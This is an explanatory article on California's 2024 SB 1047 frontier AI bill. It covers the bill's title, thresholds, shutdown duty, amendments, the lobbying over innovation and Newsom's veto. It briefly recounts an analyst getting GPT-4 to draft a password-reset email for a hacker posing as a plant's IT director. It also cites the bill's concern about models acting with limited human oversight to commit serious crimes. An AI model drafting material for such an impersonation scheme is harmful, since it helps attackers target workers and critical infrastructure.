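# The name of California's SB 1047, the Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act

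## What SB 1047 would have required and where its title came from

The Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act, better known as SB 1047, was a 2024 California bill that would have placed safety duties on developers of very large artificial intelligence (AI) models. Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced it on February 7, 2024. Both houses of the legislature passed it in August, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on September 29. The bill dealt with catastrophes, such as a chemical weapon that kills large numbers of people or a cyberattack on vital infrastructure. Its duties would have applied mainly to companies that spend more than $100 million on computing power for a single model. In the AI field, "frontier" models are the most capable general-purpose models at a given time.

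The Senate first passed the bill on May 21, by 32 votes to 1, and the Assembly passed it on August 28, by 48 to 16. Because the text had changed since May, the Senate had to vote again, and it approved the final version on August 29 by 30 to 9. Senator Scott Wiener's office gave different counts, reporting the Assembly vote as 49 to 15 in *Senator Wiener’s Landmark AI Bill Passes Assembly* and the final Senate vote as 29 to 9 in *Senator Wiener’s Landmark AI Bill Heads to the Governor*. Two bill-tracking sites, FastDemocracy and LegiScan, list the bill under the act's full name. FastDemocracy's roll call shows 48 Assembly members in favor, and LegiScan lists ten amended versions between the first text and the last. Newsom received the bill on September 9 and vetoed it twenty days later, chiefly because it singled out models by their size rather than by how people use them.

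### Three kinds of name

A California bill has a number, a formal title and usually a short title. The number, assigned on introduction, identifies this bill only as Senate Bill 1047 of the 2023–2024 session. The formal title lists the parts of state law that the bill would change. In the enrolled bill, the version that both houses passed and sent to Newsom, the formal title begins "An act to add Chapter 22.6 (commencing with Section 22602)", names the Business and Professions Code and the Government Code, and ends "relating to artificial intelligence", without mentioning safety or innovation.

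Section 1 of a bill gives the act its short title, the name used to cite it. The drafters were free to choose the wording, and in the enrolled text, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), they chose a ten-word name. The phrase also appears in the heading above the official summary and, without "Act", as the name of Chapter 22.6, which would have been added to California's business code if Newsom had signed the bill.

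### What the final text required

SB 1047 would have regulated "covered models". Before 2027, a newly trained model would have been covered if its developer used more than 10^26 arithmetic operations to train it and that computing power cost more than $100 million. The cost would have been based on the average market price of cloud computing at the start of training, as the developer reasonably assessed it, rather than on what the developer actually paid.

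If a company trained a model with 2 × 10^26 operations and the computing cost $150 million, the model would have passed both tests and the act would have applied. If the same computation cost $80 million, the act would not have covered the model. The two thresholds are equivalent when 10^18 operations cost one dollar. Above that price, any model that passes the operations test also passes the cost test. Below it, the cost test is harder to meet. At 40 cents per 10^18 operations, the price in the $80 million example, a developer would have had to use more than 2.5 × 10^26 operations to exceed the $100 million threshold. As computing became cheaper, the act would therefore have excluded larger and larger models.

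A model could also have met the definition through fine-tuning, which means adjusting an existing model by training it on additional data. A company that fine-tuned a covered model using at least 3 × 10^25 operations, at a cost above $10 million, would have created a new covered model and become its developer. From 2027 the state's Government Operations Agency was to reset both operation counts by regulation, but it could not have changed the dollar amounts, which would have risen only with inflation. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), an analysis for a hearing that June, emphasized that only the legislature could lower the $100 million floor.

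The duties were there to prevent "critical harm", of which the California Legislature listed four kinds:

- mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- mass casualties, or at least $500 million of damage, from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure that a model carries out or gives precise instructions for
- casualties or damage on the same scale from a model that acts with limited human oversight and does what would be a serious enough crime if a person did it (one that requires intent, recklessness or gross negligence)
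- other grave harms to public safety and security of comparable severity.

The model had to cause the harm or "materially enable" it. Harm did not count if it resulted from information an ordinary person could reasonably get elsewhere, or from a larger piece of software to which the model had contributed nothing material.

Before training began, a developer would have had to protect the model against theft and misuse, including by well-resourced attackers such as foreign intelligence services. It would also have needed the ability to carry out a "full shutdown", nicknamed the "kill switch", which meant stopping the training, the model itself and all derivatives under the developer's control. The center of the scheme was a safety and security protocol that the developer would have had to write. The protocol had to describe the developer's protections and its procedure for testing whether the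 model posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, in enough detail for an outsider to tell whether the developer was following the protocol. It also had to state when the developer would shut the model down. The developer would have published a redacted copy, and the Attorney General could have asked for the full one.

Before releasing the model or using it for anything beyond training and evaluation, the developer would have had to assess whether it could cause a critical harm, keep records detailed enough for others to repeat the tests, and take reasonable care to put safeguards in place. The bill would have barred the developer from releasing the model if an unreasonable risk remained. An independent auditor would have checked compliance every year from January 1, 2026. A senior officer would have had to sign an annual statement of compliance, and the company would have had 72 hours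 to report a safety incident to the Attorney General. Other sections protected employees who reported dangers and required operators of large computing clusters to identify their biggest customers.

The Attorney General could sue to enforce the bill. For a violation that caused death, injury, or loss of property, or that put public safety in imminent danger, the penalty could reach 10 percent of the cost of the computing power used in training, and 30 percent for any later violation. For the $150 million model above, the maximum penalties would be $15 million for the first violation and $45 million for a later one. A court could also award damages or order the company to change its conduct.

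### From "Safety" to "Safe and Secure Innovation"

Senator Scott Wiener's first attempt at such a law had a plainer name, the "Safety in Artificial Intelligence Act" (SB 294). His office announced it in September 2023 in *Senator Wiener Introduces Safety Framework in Artificial Intelligence Legislation*. It was an intent bill, which states what the legislature means to do but cannot yet move through the usual stages; Wiener wanted reactions before he wrote a full text. LegiPlex's *California Senate Bill SB294 Drafts & Versions* dates the bill's introduction to February 2, 2023, seven months before Wiener presented it as an AI measure. BABL AI's *California Bill Calls for AI Regulation and Proposed Research Cloud* (2023) instead calls it the "Safety Framework in Artificial Intelligence Act", probably following the headline of Wiener's release.

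Much of SB 1047 was already in SB 294, an outline that called for safety testing, disclosure of plans to the state, liability for foreseeable harm and checks on the customers of cloud companies. SB 294 also proposed CalCompute, a public computing cluster at the state's universities for researchers and small developers who could not afford their own large-scale computing.

Wiener was already emphasizing innovation in his press release for the earlier bill, SB 294. His office presented CalCompute as a way to keep California "the center of AI innovation" and said the framework would support innovation and steer it away from danger. Paul Christiano, founder of the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit whose advice went into the bill, promised safety measures "without meaningfully slowing down innovation". But the word appeared only in the body of the release, while the headline and the bill's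 title referred to safety.

By February 2024, support for innovation had moved into the headline. The Office of Senator Scott Wiener's *Senator Wiener Introduces Legislation to Ensure Safe Development of Large-Scale Artificial Intelligence* continues its headline with "Support AI Innovation in California", and its opening paragraph pairs safety standards for developers of the most powerful systems with CalCompute for everyone else. Wiener's office also reassured smaller companies that the duties would not apply to startups with less powerful models and that the bill created "no new obligations for startups or business customers of AI products." By contrast, the SB 294 release had mentioned small businesses mostly as users of CalCompute.

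The rest of the title came from words already in use. In October 2023, President Joe Biden signed an executive order on the "safe, secure, and trustworthy" development and use of AI. KQED's *California Lawmakers Take On AI Regulation With a Host of Bills* reported that Wiener said SB 1047 drew heavily on the order. The bill also used the order's threshold of 10^26 operations, as MultiState's *California’s Focus on AI Development* pointed out. "Safe and Secure" probably has the same origin, though the pairing is common enough that the drafters could have arrived at it independently. If they did borrow it, they dropped "trustworthy" and replaced "development and use" with "innovation".

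"Frontier" was also an established policy term. The law firm Akin, in *California Senate Bill 294* (October 2023), noted that Wiener's outline used the word without defining it, and that it generally referred to the next generation of models. Akin quoted the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, which defined frontier models as large-scale models that go beyond the capabilities of the most advanced existing ones. SB 1047 used "frontier" in its title and in the name of the nine-member Board of Frontier Models it would have created, but its list of definitions did not include the word, and its requirements would have applied to "covered models".

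### "Systems" becomes "Models"

The bill Wiener introduced had a slightly different short title, the *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (California Legislature, 2024). "Systems" appeared in the heading, in Section 1 and in the name of the new chapter, and Wiener's February release also mostly used that word. But the bill's definitions already used "model", as in "artificial intelligence model", "covered model" and "derivative model".

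The correction from "Systems" to "Models", if it was one, came in two steps. On April 8, 2024, the heading still called the bill the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024), but Section 1 and the chapter name already had "Models". The April 8 text shows deleted words next to their replacements, and it has no deleted "Systems" in Section 1, so that section must have changed in the only earlier round of amendments, on March 20. The Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis of the March 20 version, *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024), supports this date, because it has the old name in its subject line but describes the bill as establishing the "Models Act". The heading changed on April 16, and the bill became the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier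 Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024) throughout.

"Models" fitted the bill's definitions better, though the choice of word made no substantive difference. The duties applied to a trained model and its copies, not to every product built around one.

The April 16 version also renamed the "positive safety determination" a "limited duty exemption", but kept the test almost word for word. Under the bill as introduced, a developer had to determine before training whether it could make a positive safety determination. It could do so if it could reasonably exclude the possibility that the model had a "hazardous capability", or might come close to having one, even after later modification and with a margin for safety. A hazardous capability was an ability to enable catastrophic harm that would be significantly harder to cause without the model. A developer that could make the determination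 was exempt from most of the duties.

When "positive safety determination" became "limited duty exemption," the bill also made the determination optional for developers instead of mandatory. Otherwise, the new label changed only how readers would understand the term. "Positive safety determination" sounds like a certificate that a model is safe, which a company might reasonably fear to sign under penalty of perjury before the model exists. "Limited duty exemption" describes the legal effect without implying that the model is safe. The new name did not last long, because the Assembly privacy committee's amendments removed the exemption in June, and the final bill contains neither phrase.

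### What "innovation" rested on

Most of the title has solid provisions beneath it, as a comparison with the enrolled text makes plain.

| Words in the title | Provisions in the final bill |
|---|---|
| Safe | Tests for critical harm, full shutdown, the bar on releasing a model that poses an unreasonable risk, incident reports |
| Secure | Protection of the model against theft, unauthorized access and misuse |
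| Innovation | Three of the four legislative findings; CalCompute |
| Frontier | The Board of Frontier Models; no definition |
| Artificial Intelligence Models | The definitions of "artificial intelligence" and "covered model" |

The ideas of "Safe" and "Secure" also appear in the name of the safety and security protocol that a developer would have had to follow, but the word "innovation" is absent, apart from the chapter's heading, from the sections on developers' duties, audits and enforcement by the Attorney General.

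It appears in the findings, which are statements of belief and purpose that a legislature may put at the start of a bill and that impose no obligations. In Section 2, the California Legislature declared that California leads the world in AI innovation and research, that AI could "catalyze innovation" in fields such as medicine and wildfire prevention, and that the state should make sure innovation and computing power are accessible to academic researchers and startups as well as large companies. The remaining finding concerns weapons of mass destruction. These passages stayed the same from February to September.

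CalCompute was the one provision that might have produced some innovation, and the final bill scaled it back. The February bill would have had the Department of Technology commission consultants to create the cluster, with a primary focus on research into the "safe and secure deployment" of large models and on "fostering equitable innovation". That wording comes close to explaining the title, since it contains "safe", "secure" and "innovation", and uses "large-scale" where the title has "frontier". The final bill would have had a 14-member consortium write a framework for creating CalCompute by January 1, 2026, including an analysis of its cost and possible funding sources, but only if a future state budget provided the money. It also dropped provisions for transparent pricing of computing power and a ban on price discrimination, both of which Senator Scott Wiener's office had advertised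 in February. The office later said in *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill* that the bill "established CalCompute", which describes the February version better than the one Newsom vetoed.

The title can also be read more generously, as naming the kind of innovation that the act would permit, with the safety duties making it safe and secure. The grammar supports this reading, since "safe and secure" describes the innovation. On this reading, innovation did not need provisions of its own, because the bill left alone everyone below the thresholds and might help the industry by easing public fear of AI. The February release makes both arguments, that the duties reach only "the handful of extremely large AI developers" and that people have to trust a new technology before they will adopt it widely. By August Wiener had a slogan for this, "Innovation and safety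 can go hand in hand". But this reading depends on a prediction about what the duties would do, and anyone who expected them to slow developers down had no reason to accept it.

The reason "Innovation" went into the title has to be inferred. Wiener's February release refers to the bill only by its number. The timing, the new headline and the promises to startups suggest that the word was meant to answer an objection any AI bill in California could expect, that it would drive away the industry. But a drafter who simply wanted the name to cover both halves of the bill, the duties and CalCompute, could have written the same words.

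A statement from one of the bill's sponsors is one clue to who wrote its language about innovation. In California, sponsors are groups that back a bill from outside the legislature and often help draft it. SB 1047 had three: the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Encode Justice and Economic Security California. In the February release, Nathan Calvin of the Center for AI Safety Action Fund praised the bill in terms that follow its last finding almost phrase by phrase, including the state's "essential role to play" and innovation that is "accessible to academic researchers and startups". Either Calvin was paraphrasing the bill or the same people wrote both. If the same people wrote both, then a safety organization, rather than the industry's allies in the legislature, was behind some of the bill's language about innovation, though we still wouldn't know who wrote Section 1.

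## The dispute over innovation and the veto, 2024

Opponents of SB 1047 predicted that it would hinder the innovation promised in its title. Local News Matters' *Why Silicon Valley is trying so hard to kill this AI regulation* (2024) reported that by mid-August 2024 Meta had told lawmakers the bill would "deter AI innovation in California", and Google had told them it would make the state "one of the world's least favorable jurisdictions" for AI. Opponents made separate claims about open models, startups, where companies would settle and which government should make the rules. Wiener addressed some of these by amending the bill in June and August.

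### Open models and liability

The developer of an open model publishes its weights, the numbers that training produces, so that anyone can download, run and modify it. The developer cannot then recall the model or see what people do with it, whereas a company that only sells access to its model can refuse dangerous requests and close accounts. SB 1047 would have held both kinds of developer responsible for guarding against critical harm, including harm from versions that other people had modified. Opponents argued that a cautious company would therefore stop publishing weights.

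Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, which publishes open models, argued that developers would stop releasing such models if the law made them liable for whatever others built. Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist at Stanford, was more worried about the people who depend on these releases. University laboratories and small companies cannot afford to train the largest models, so they use the ones that richer companies give away. *‘Godmother of AI’ Warns SB 1047 AI Bill Restricts Innovation*, published by the California Chamber of Commerce (CalChamber), quotes Li's commentary for Fortune, in which she wrote that the bill would "stifle our open-source community, and hamstring academic AI research". The same week, according to CalChamber (2024), researchers at seven University of California campuses, Stanford and the University of Southern California sent a letter opposing the bill.

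Li also objected to the "kill switch", arguing that programmers would hesitate to build on a model that its developer might turn off. The final text did not support this objection. As the Carnegie Endowment (2024) explained, amendments limited the shutdown duty to models "controlled by the developer", which excludes a copy on a university's own computers.

On August 19, Zoe Lofgren and Anna Eshoo, two California Democrats in the US House of Representatives, wrote to the speaker of the state Assembly that the bill would push developers toward closed models, although much of the progress in AI had come from open source and open science (Lofgren and Eshoo, 2024). They doubted that the bill would make Californians any safer, because a developer in another state could release the same model over the internet. The bill would have applied to any developer doing business in California, wherever it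 released its models, which weakens this last point.

Lawrence Lessig, a Harvard law professor who founded the open-licensing organization Creative Commons, thought the bill would help open models. He argued that requiring developers to test models before publishing them would make harm, and liability for it, less likely, and so make open models more popular with the people who build on them. Greater demand would not resolve LeCun's objection, though, which was about supply. Startups may well prefer tested open models, but they would not benefit from that if Meta stopped publishing them.

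Supporters wrote in *What does SB 1047 do and why is it needed?*, a list of questions and answers on their campaign website, that a developer could still publish a covered model after testing it and reasonably determining that it lacked "highly hazardous capabilities". They added that no existing model had such capabilities. The bill was meant to stop the release of any model that plainly could help someone build a biological weapon, so the two sides differed mainly over how often an honest developer would be unsure whether a model had such capabilities.

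### Startups, vague standards and perjury

Dean Ball, a policy analyst, raised the startup problem the week the bill was introduced. In *California's Effort to Strangle AI*, published in Hyperdimensional, he pointed out that the February text covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations and any model likely to perform about as well as those. Open-source developers regularly matched older models with ones a fraction of the size, so the bill could have covered a startup's efficient model even if the startup had spent little on it.

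Ball also doubted that anyone could "reasonably exclude" a dangerous capability before training, as the February text asked developers to do. His example was a hacker with poor English who poses as the IT director of a wastewater plant and asks a language model for an email telling employees to reset their passwords. The hacker then adds the malicious link. Ball got GPT-4, a closed model that had gone through extensive safety testing, to write the email. The example shows how hard it is to rule out every contribution to a crime. It applies less to the final bill, which did not count information that an ordinary person could reasonably get elsewhere.

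Investors made the same complaint more broadly. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (2024) wrote to Wiener on August 2 that the bill would "hinder innovation and investment" and put "unnecessary and arbitrary obstacles" in the industry's way. Y Combinator, which funds and trains startups, and more than 130 founders warned in a letter that "vague language" could "kill California tech". A startup may have to drop a project if it can't pay lawyers, as a large company can, to work out what an unclear duty means.

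The bill's penalties made the vagueness more frightening. Until August, the bill would have required developers to certify their compliance under penalty of perjury, and the industry group Chamber of Progress noted in *SB 1047 Pushes Tech Innovation out of CA* that perjury in California carries up to four years in prison. Ball wrote that a developer who was wrong about a model's safety would be guilty of a felony, but this is incorrect because perjury requires a person to knowingly make a false statement. People had described the bill as everything from "light-touch" to "authoritarian", and Brookings published *Misrepresentations of California’s AI safety bill* (2024).

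Andrew Ng, a computer scientist and AI entrepreneur, objected to the bill's basic approach. In *The Problem With California's AI Bill* (Time, 2024), he argued that lawmakers should regulate applications of AI rather than the underlying technology, because the developer of a general-purpose tool cannot foresee everything people will do with it. He preferred laws against specific abuses such as deepfake pornography. Redrafting the developers' duties could not have satisfied this objection, because SB 1047 regulated models by design.

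Wiener regularly answered concerns about startups by pointing to the cost threshold. A company that spent $5 million on training would have had no duties as the developer of a covered model, however good its model was. Critics then attacked the threshold itself. A coalition letter, published as R Street Institute's *Coalition Urges Governor Newsom To Consider Vetoing SB 1047*, called the average market price of computing "difficult to impossible" to determine. But only a company spending close to $100 million would need to know that price precisely, and under the final text, the developer's own reasonable assessment was enough.

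Jess Miers, a law professor, predicted in Techdirt's *SB 1047* that better hardware would bring smaller developers under the bill within five to ten years. But cheaper computing would have made the bill's $100 million cost test harder to meet. Miers also described BERT, a Google language model from 2018, as a covered model. BERT was far smaller than GPT-3, which by the article's own estimate took about 10^23 operations to train, a thousandth of the bill's threshold.

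Miers had a better argument about the bill's indirect effects. Companies held responsible for what others built from their models might forbid modification, and many startups depend on modifying other companies' models. Exempting the startups would not have prevented this.

Lofgren and Eshoo even objected to the bill's threshold. If only a few big firms had to comply, they wrote, those firms could bend the regulatory process to protect their own position. Meta and Google opposed the bill, however, and The Nation (2024) reported on August 15 that none of the major AI companies supported it.

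### Leaving California, or leaving it to Congress

OpenAI (2024) opposed the bill in an August 21 letter to Wiener, warning that it would "slow the pace of innovation" and drive engineers and entrepreneurs out of the state. OpenAI quoted a letter that Lofgren (2024) had sent Wiener two weeks earlier, in which she warned that companies might incorporate elsewhere or keep their models off the California market.

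Fortune (2024) reported that Wiener called this a "tired argument". The bill applied to companies doing business in California, so it gave developers no legal reason to relocate. A developer that moved its headquarters to Texas but kept selling to Californians would have had the same duties. A company could still have withheld a model from California, the other possibility Lofgren raised, but it would have lost a very large market.

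OpenAI put more weight on the claim that the federal government should regulate the subject. It argued that biological and nuclear weapons are matters of national security, and that states competing with federal agencies for the few available experts would weaken both state and federal efforts. It did not object to states dealing with deepfakes, bias in hiring and the building of data centers. The three federal bills it endorsed in the letter would have supported AI education, the US AI Safety Institute and shared computing for research, but none would have required companies to test a model before releasing it.

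Members of Congress made a similar case. On August 15, eight California Democrats in the House asked Newsom to veto the bill if it passed, which they called "somewhat unusual" for sitting members, according to Government Technology. Nancy Pelosi, the former speaker of the House, said the next day that many in Congress considered the bill "well-intentioned but ill informed", in a statement quoted on Longterm Wiki. Silicon Republic's *Nancy Pelosi latest to oppose California AI safety bill* (2024) also quoted her calling the bill "more harmful than helpful". Lofgren and Eshoo said that they had defended California's privacy and clean-air laws against federal preemption, but that this time the state should defer.

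Wiener agreed that a federal law would be better but, according to MultiState's *California Committee Advances Major AI Legislation But with Changes*, he replied that Congress was doing nothing. Lofgren and Eshoo could point to hearings, a task force and bills under discussion, but no equivalent federal law.

### What the amendments conceded

Wiener made concessions in two rounds. He amended the bill on June 5, and the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection proposed more changes to that version at its hearing on June 18. The larger concessions came on August 15, when the bill left the Assembly Appropriations Committee with "significant amendments", according to Campus Technology's *California AI Regulation Bill Advances to Assembly Vote with Key Amendments* (2024).

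| Earlier text | Amended text | Complaint it addressed |
|---|---|---|
| Covered any model with performance similar to one trained on 10^26 operations | Required more than 10^26 operations and a cost above $100 million (June) | Startups with efficient models would fall under the bill |
| No dollar minimum for fine-tuning | Fine-tuning creates a new covered model only if it costs more than $10 million (August) | Startups that adapt open models would take on a developer's duties |
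| A Frontier Model Division that could charge developers fees | No division; its remaining tasks go to an existing agency and a Board of Frontier Models (August) | California would create a costly new regulator |
| Certification under penalty of perjury | Signed statements without a criminal penalty (August) | Developers could go to prison |
| "Reasonable assurance" against critical harm | "Reasonable care" (August) | No developer could give such an assurance |

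The last change, from "reasonable assurance" to "reasonable care", affected the whole bill. "Reasonable assurance" sounds like a promise that the model will not pose an unreasonable risk. "Reasonable care" is the ordinary standard of negligence law, under which a court would judge a developer's conduct by what a sensible developer would have done in the same position. Supporters said existing law already required this of developers. Miers still found the phrase vague enough to cause years of litigation, though the same complaint applies to most of negligence law.

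Under the amendment's $10 million threshold, a startup that spent $200,000 adapting an open model would not have become the developer of a new covered model. Its version would have remained a derivative of the original, and the company that published the original would still have had to take reasonable care over it. The amendment therefore addressed much of Y Combinator's concern but very little of LeCun's.

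Among the large developers, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, changed its position the most. In July it had offered to support the bill if Wiener amended it, objecting mainly to the new state agency and to enforcement before any harm had occurred. Wiener then dropped the agency, the Frontier Model Division, and narrowed the Attorney General's power to seek penalties before harm occurred. On August 21, the day of OpenAI's letter, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote to Newsom that the bill's benefits now probably outweighed its costs, but that the company was not certain. The bill's sponsors, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Encode Justice and Economic Security California Action, later shortened this in *Governor Newsom Vetoes AI Safety Bill SB 1047, Disappointing Advocates* (2024), reporting that Anthropic believed the bill was "good on balance".

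Lofgren and Eshoo acknowledged "great improvements" to the bill. They liked the new public reporting requirements, the whistleblower protections and CalCompute, though they noted that CalCompute's funding was unclear. They still asked the Assembly to reject the bill because they saw no sound evidence for the main duties it would impose.

### The veto message

Most of the argument in Newsom's veto message of September 29 concerns safety. Newsom (2024) defined the key question as whether to regulate by "the cost and number of computations" or by a system's actual risks. He wrote that a law aimed only at the largest models "could give the public a false sense of security", because smaller, specialized models might prove "equally or even more dangerous". He added that the bill ignored whether a system worked in a high-risk setting, made critical decisions or used sensitive data, and applied strict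 standards "to even the most basic functions" of a large system.

Small models can be dangerous, but the bill would not have covered them. A specialized model that designs toxins might cost far less than the bill's $100 million threshold. But the threshold was largely meant to reassure startups, and lowering it would have brought back the complaints that Wiener had spent the summer answering. The February text's clause on similar performance had covered some cheaper models, though probably not a narrow one for designing toxins. In a statement from his office, Wiener responded that Newsom had criticized the bill both for not going far enough and for going too far.

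The remark about basic functions is less persuasive. The developer of a covered model that summarized emails would have had to test it for critical harm, not for the quality of its summaries. Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who supported the bill, wrote in *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047* that its safeguards mostly consisted of having a policy, disclosing it and following it.

Newsom's veto message mentions harm to innovation once, at the end of the sentence on small models, where he warned of "curtailing the very innovation that fuels advancement in favor of the public good". The sentence is loosely constructed, starting with the dangers of small models and ending with the effect of regulating large ones. He did not explain how the bill would curtail innovation, mention open models, perjury or startups, or predict that companies would leave. He did state that 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies were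 in California. The bill's sponsors used the same figure that day to argue that the veto was a setback for the whole world.

Newsom also rejected opponents' arguments that there was no problem to solve or that California had no role, and wrote that a "California-only approach may well be warranted" if Congress did not act. He agreed with Wiener that the state could not wait for a catastrophe, but he asked for a law based on "empirical evidence and science", much as Lofgren and Eshoo had. Lofgren praised the veto in House Science Committee Democrats' *Ranking Member Lofgren Commends Governor Newsom for Veto* (2024) and repeated that the issue belonged at the federal level, the point on which Newsom had been least willing to agree.

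### Whether anyone argued about the title

The bill's leading critics did not object to its title. OpenAI put the full title in the subject line of its letter and added "OPPOSE". Lofgren and Eshoo gave it in their first sentence, then discussed the bill's substance. Neither they nor Ball, Miers or the Chamber of Progress called the name misleading.

A few opponents came close to criticizing the bill's name. Ball put quotation marks around "frontier" and wrote that the bill only "claims" to focus on such models, a fair criticism of the February text. The AI Alliance, an association of companies and research institutions that favors open AI, said that the bill would "slow innovation, thwart advancements in safety and security" and so contradict its "stated purpose". Innovation, safety and security are all in the title, but the Alliance did not mention it. Miers warned that California would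 destroy "the very industry it claims to protect".

The opponents may have shown this restraint partly because they used the same vocabulary, which would have made it hard to object to the phrase "Safe and Secure Innovation." OpenAI endorsed the Future of AI Innovation Act, whose purpose, it said, was to give the AI Safety Institute the backing of Congress. An article from a startup advocacy group, *California AI Bill is Wrongheaded and Threatens American Innovation* (2024), praised the "SAFE Innovation Framework" that Senate Majority Leader Chuck Schumer had proposed in 2023.

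Supporters did echo the title's wording, though none seems to have offered the name itself as evidence of what the bill would do. Their campaign website had "safe", "secure" and "AI" in its address, and its page *Join the SB 1047 coalition* invited organizations to show their support for "ensuring safe and secure AI innovation through SB 1047". The scripts on that page for individual callers and letter writers were about safety and did not use the word "innovation". When the Assembly passed the bill, Nathan Calvin of the Center for AI Safety Action Fund said in a release from the Office of Senator Scott Wiener that it would "drive both safety and innovation at the frontier of generative AI". The Future of Life Institute (2024), a nonprofit concerned with risks from advanced technology, bought an advertisement asking Newsom to "Protect the public. Protect innovation."

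The bill's name would have been poor evidence. A title can help rebut a complaint about a bill's aims, such as the startup group's claim that SB 1047 treated AI as "an inherent threat to the world", by showing that the legislature wants the technology to develop. But founders afraid of perjury charges needed the perjury clause removed, and startups with cheap, capable models needed the dollar threshold. Wiener made both changes and kept the name.

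Ordinary amendments could not have resolved other objections either. Exempting publishers of open models from responsibility for modified versions would have left a gap where the bill's supporters saw a danger. Wiener would have had to redefine "covered model" to satisfy Newsom on model size, and withdraw the bill to satisfy Pelosi.

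## How the number replaced the title, 2024

The number 1047 reflects only the order in which the bill was introduced. The California Senate numbers its bills consecutively through each two-year session and then starts again at SB 1, so any session with enough Senate bills will have its own SB 1047. In the 2025–2026 session, senators had introduced 864 bills by the end of the first year and had reached SB 1046 by the end of February 11, 2026, according to the California Senate's *Senate Weekly History* (2026). The next day, Senators Niello and Allen introduced a new SB 1047, a public health bill that would amend the Health and Safety Code.

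Legislative staff get around this by adding the author's name and the session. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), an analysis for a hearing that April, has Wiener's name beside the number and "2023-2024 Regular Session" above it. Almost nobody outside the Capitol added these details, and in 2024 only one SB 1047 was under debate.

### Title first, then the number

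Wiener's press release of February 2024 already used the number alone, so the number did not gradually replace the title. People who did give the title usually gave it near the top of a document, as a formality, and then switched to the number. Nobody seems to have counted how often people used each name, so the evidence is a set of examples.

On March 11, the Chamber of Progress (2024) wrote to the Senate Judiciary Committee to oppose "SB 1047 the Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act". On August 22, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Newsom Letter SB 1047* (2024) gave the title in quotation marks in its opening sentence, then referred to the requirements "put forth in SB 1047". On August 30, SIIA's *Request for Veto of SB 1047* (2024), a letter from technology trade groups, gave the title in its subject line and first sentence, then used "SB 1047" when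 arguing that the bill would undermine innovation. In another veto request, published by CCIA (2024), industry groups supported "the safe and responsible innovation of AI", a phrase close to the bill's title, and then wrote that "the solution is not SB 1047".

One letter shows how little attention the title got. The R Street Institute's *Coalition Letter on California bill SB-1047*, which the International Center for Law & Economics (2024) also posted, calls the bill the "Systems Act" in its heading and first sentence, though the legislature had finished changing "Systems" to "Models" on April 16. The signers objected to the $100 million threshold, which Wiener added only in June, so they had read a recent version of the bill and still used its old name. After the first sentence, they wrote "SB 1047" every time. Another group of opponents put the number in their website's address. Their *Open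 Letter* to Newsom gives the number correctly but misspells the senator's name as "Weiner".

Supporters also used the number. The Future of Life Institute ended its advertisement with "Sign SB1047 today." When the Assembly passed the bill, Nathan Calvin of the Center for AI Safety Action Fund said, "We will be safer with SB 1047," in a release from Senator Scott Wiener's office. After the veto, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Encode Justice and Economic Security California Action used the full title once, in the first sentence of their joint statement. Astral Codex Ten's *SB 1047 Our Side of the Story*, a blog post sympathetic to the bill, drops the "SB" and refers to the "pro-1047 community".

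People had practical reasons to use the number. The title is long, and its initials, SSIFAIMA, don't spell anything. State procedures also used bill numbers. The campaign page *Join the SB 1047 coalition* told people writing to Newsom to choose "An Active Bill" on the governor's website and then select SB 1047. The number may also have suited opponents because it let them attack the bill without repeating the words "safe and secure innovation", though none of them gave this as a reason.

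Some journalists used neither the bill's number nor its title in their headlines. Fortune's headline on the veto called the measure a "controversial AI safety bill" and added that the tech industry saw it as an "innovation killer" (Brice, 2024). Anyone who read only that headline would have learned that the bill was about safety and that its opponents were the ones arguing for innovation. The bill's sponsors also called it an "AI safety bill" in the headline of their statement on the veto, leaving out the mention of innovation that was supposed to reassure the industry.

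### "Kill switch" and "circuit breaker"

The full shutdown requirement got its own nickname, "kill switch". The term was not always hostile. In May 2024 CNBC used it for AI companies' voluntary promise to stop work on a model if they could not reduce its risks. On June 7, Ars Technica ran a Financial Times story under the headline "Outcry from big AI firms over California AI 'kill switch' bill", which named the whole bill after that one requirement.

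In August, Fei-Fei Li used the phrase in her Fortune commentary. Astral Codex Ten quotes a passage that calls Li's claim about the kill switch and open models false. The passage also notes that the letter from members of Congress and Nancy Pelosi's statement both cited the commentary.

The nickname is roughly right for a closed model, which a company can shut down for everyone. It is least accurate for open models, the ones Li was worried about, because the final bill did not cover copies outside the developer's control. The nickname is also unclear about who would hold the switch, which under the bill was the developer.

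Lawrence Lessig, who supported the bill, called the same requirement a "circuit breaker". The term is gentler because a circuit breaker cuts the power when something goes wrong and can then be reset. It also fits the requirement's purpose better, since the developer's protocol had to state when a shutdown would happen. But a circuit breaker trips automatically, whereas the bill left the decision to people at the company.

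Pollsters used plainer wording than "kill switch". In July the Artificial Intelligence Policy Institute (AIPI), a think tank that advocates oversight of AI, asked Californians whether models should have "emergency shutdown capabilities" so that developers could disable instances of their model "in their position", probably a slip for "possession". In AIPI's *SB 1047 Survey* (2024), 73 percent were in favor and 6 percent against. The question limited the shutdown to copies the developer holds, a limit that "kill switch" leaves out. None of the published questions on the bill used the nickname, so we can't tell how many people it would have put off.

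### What the polls asked

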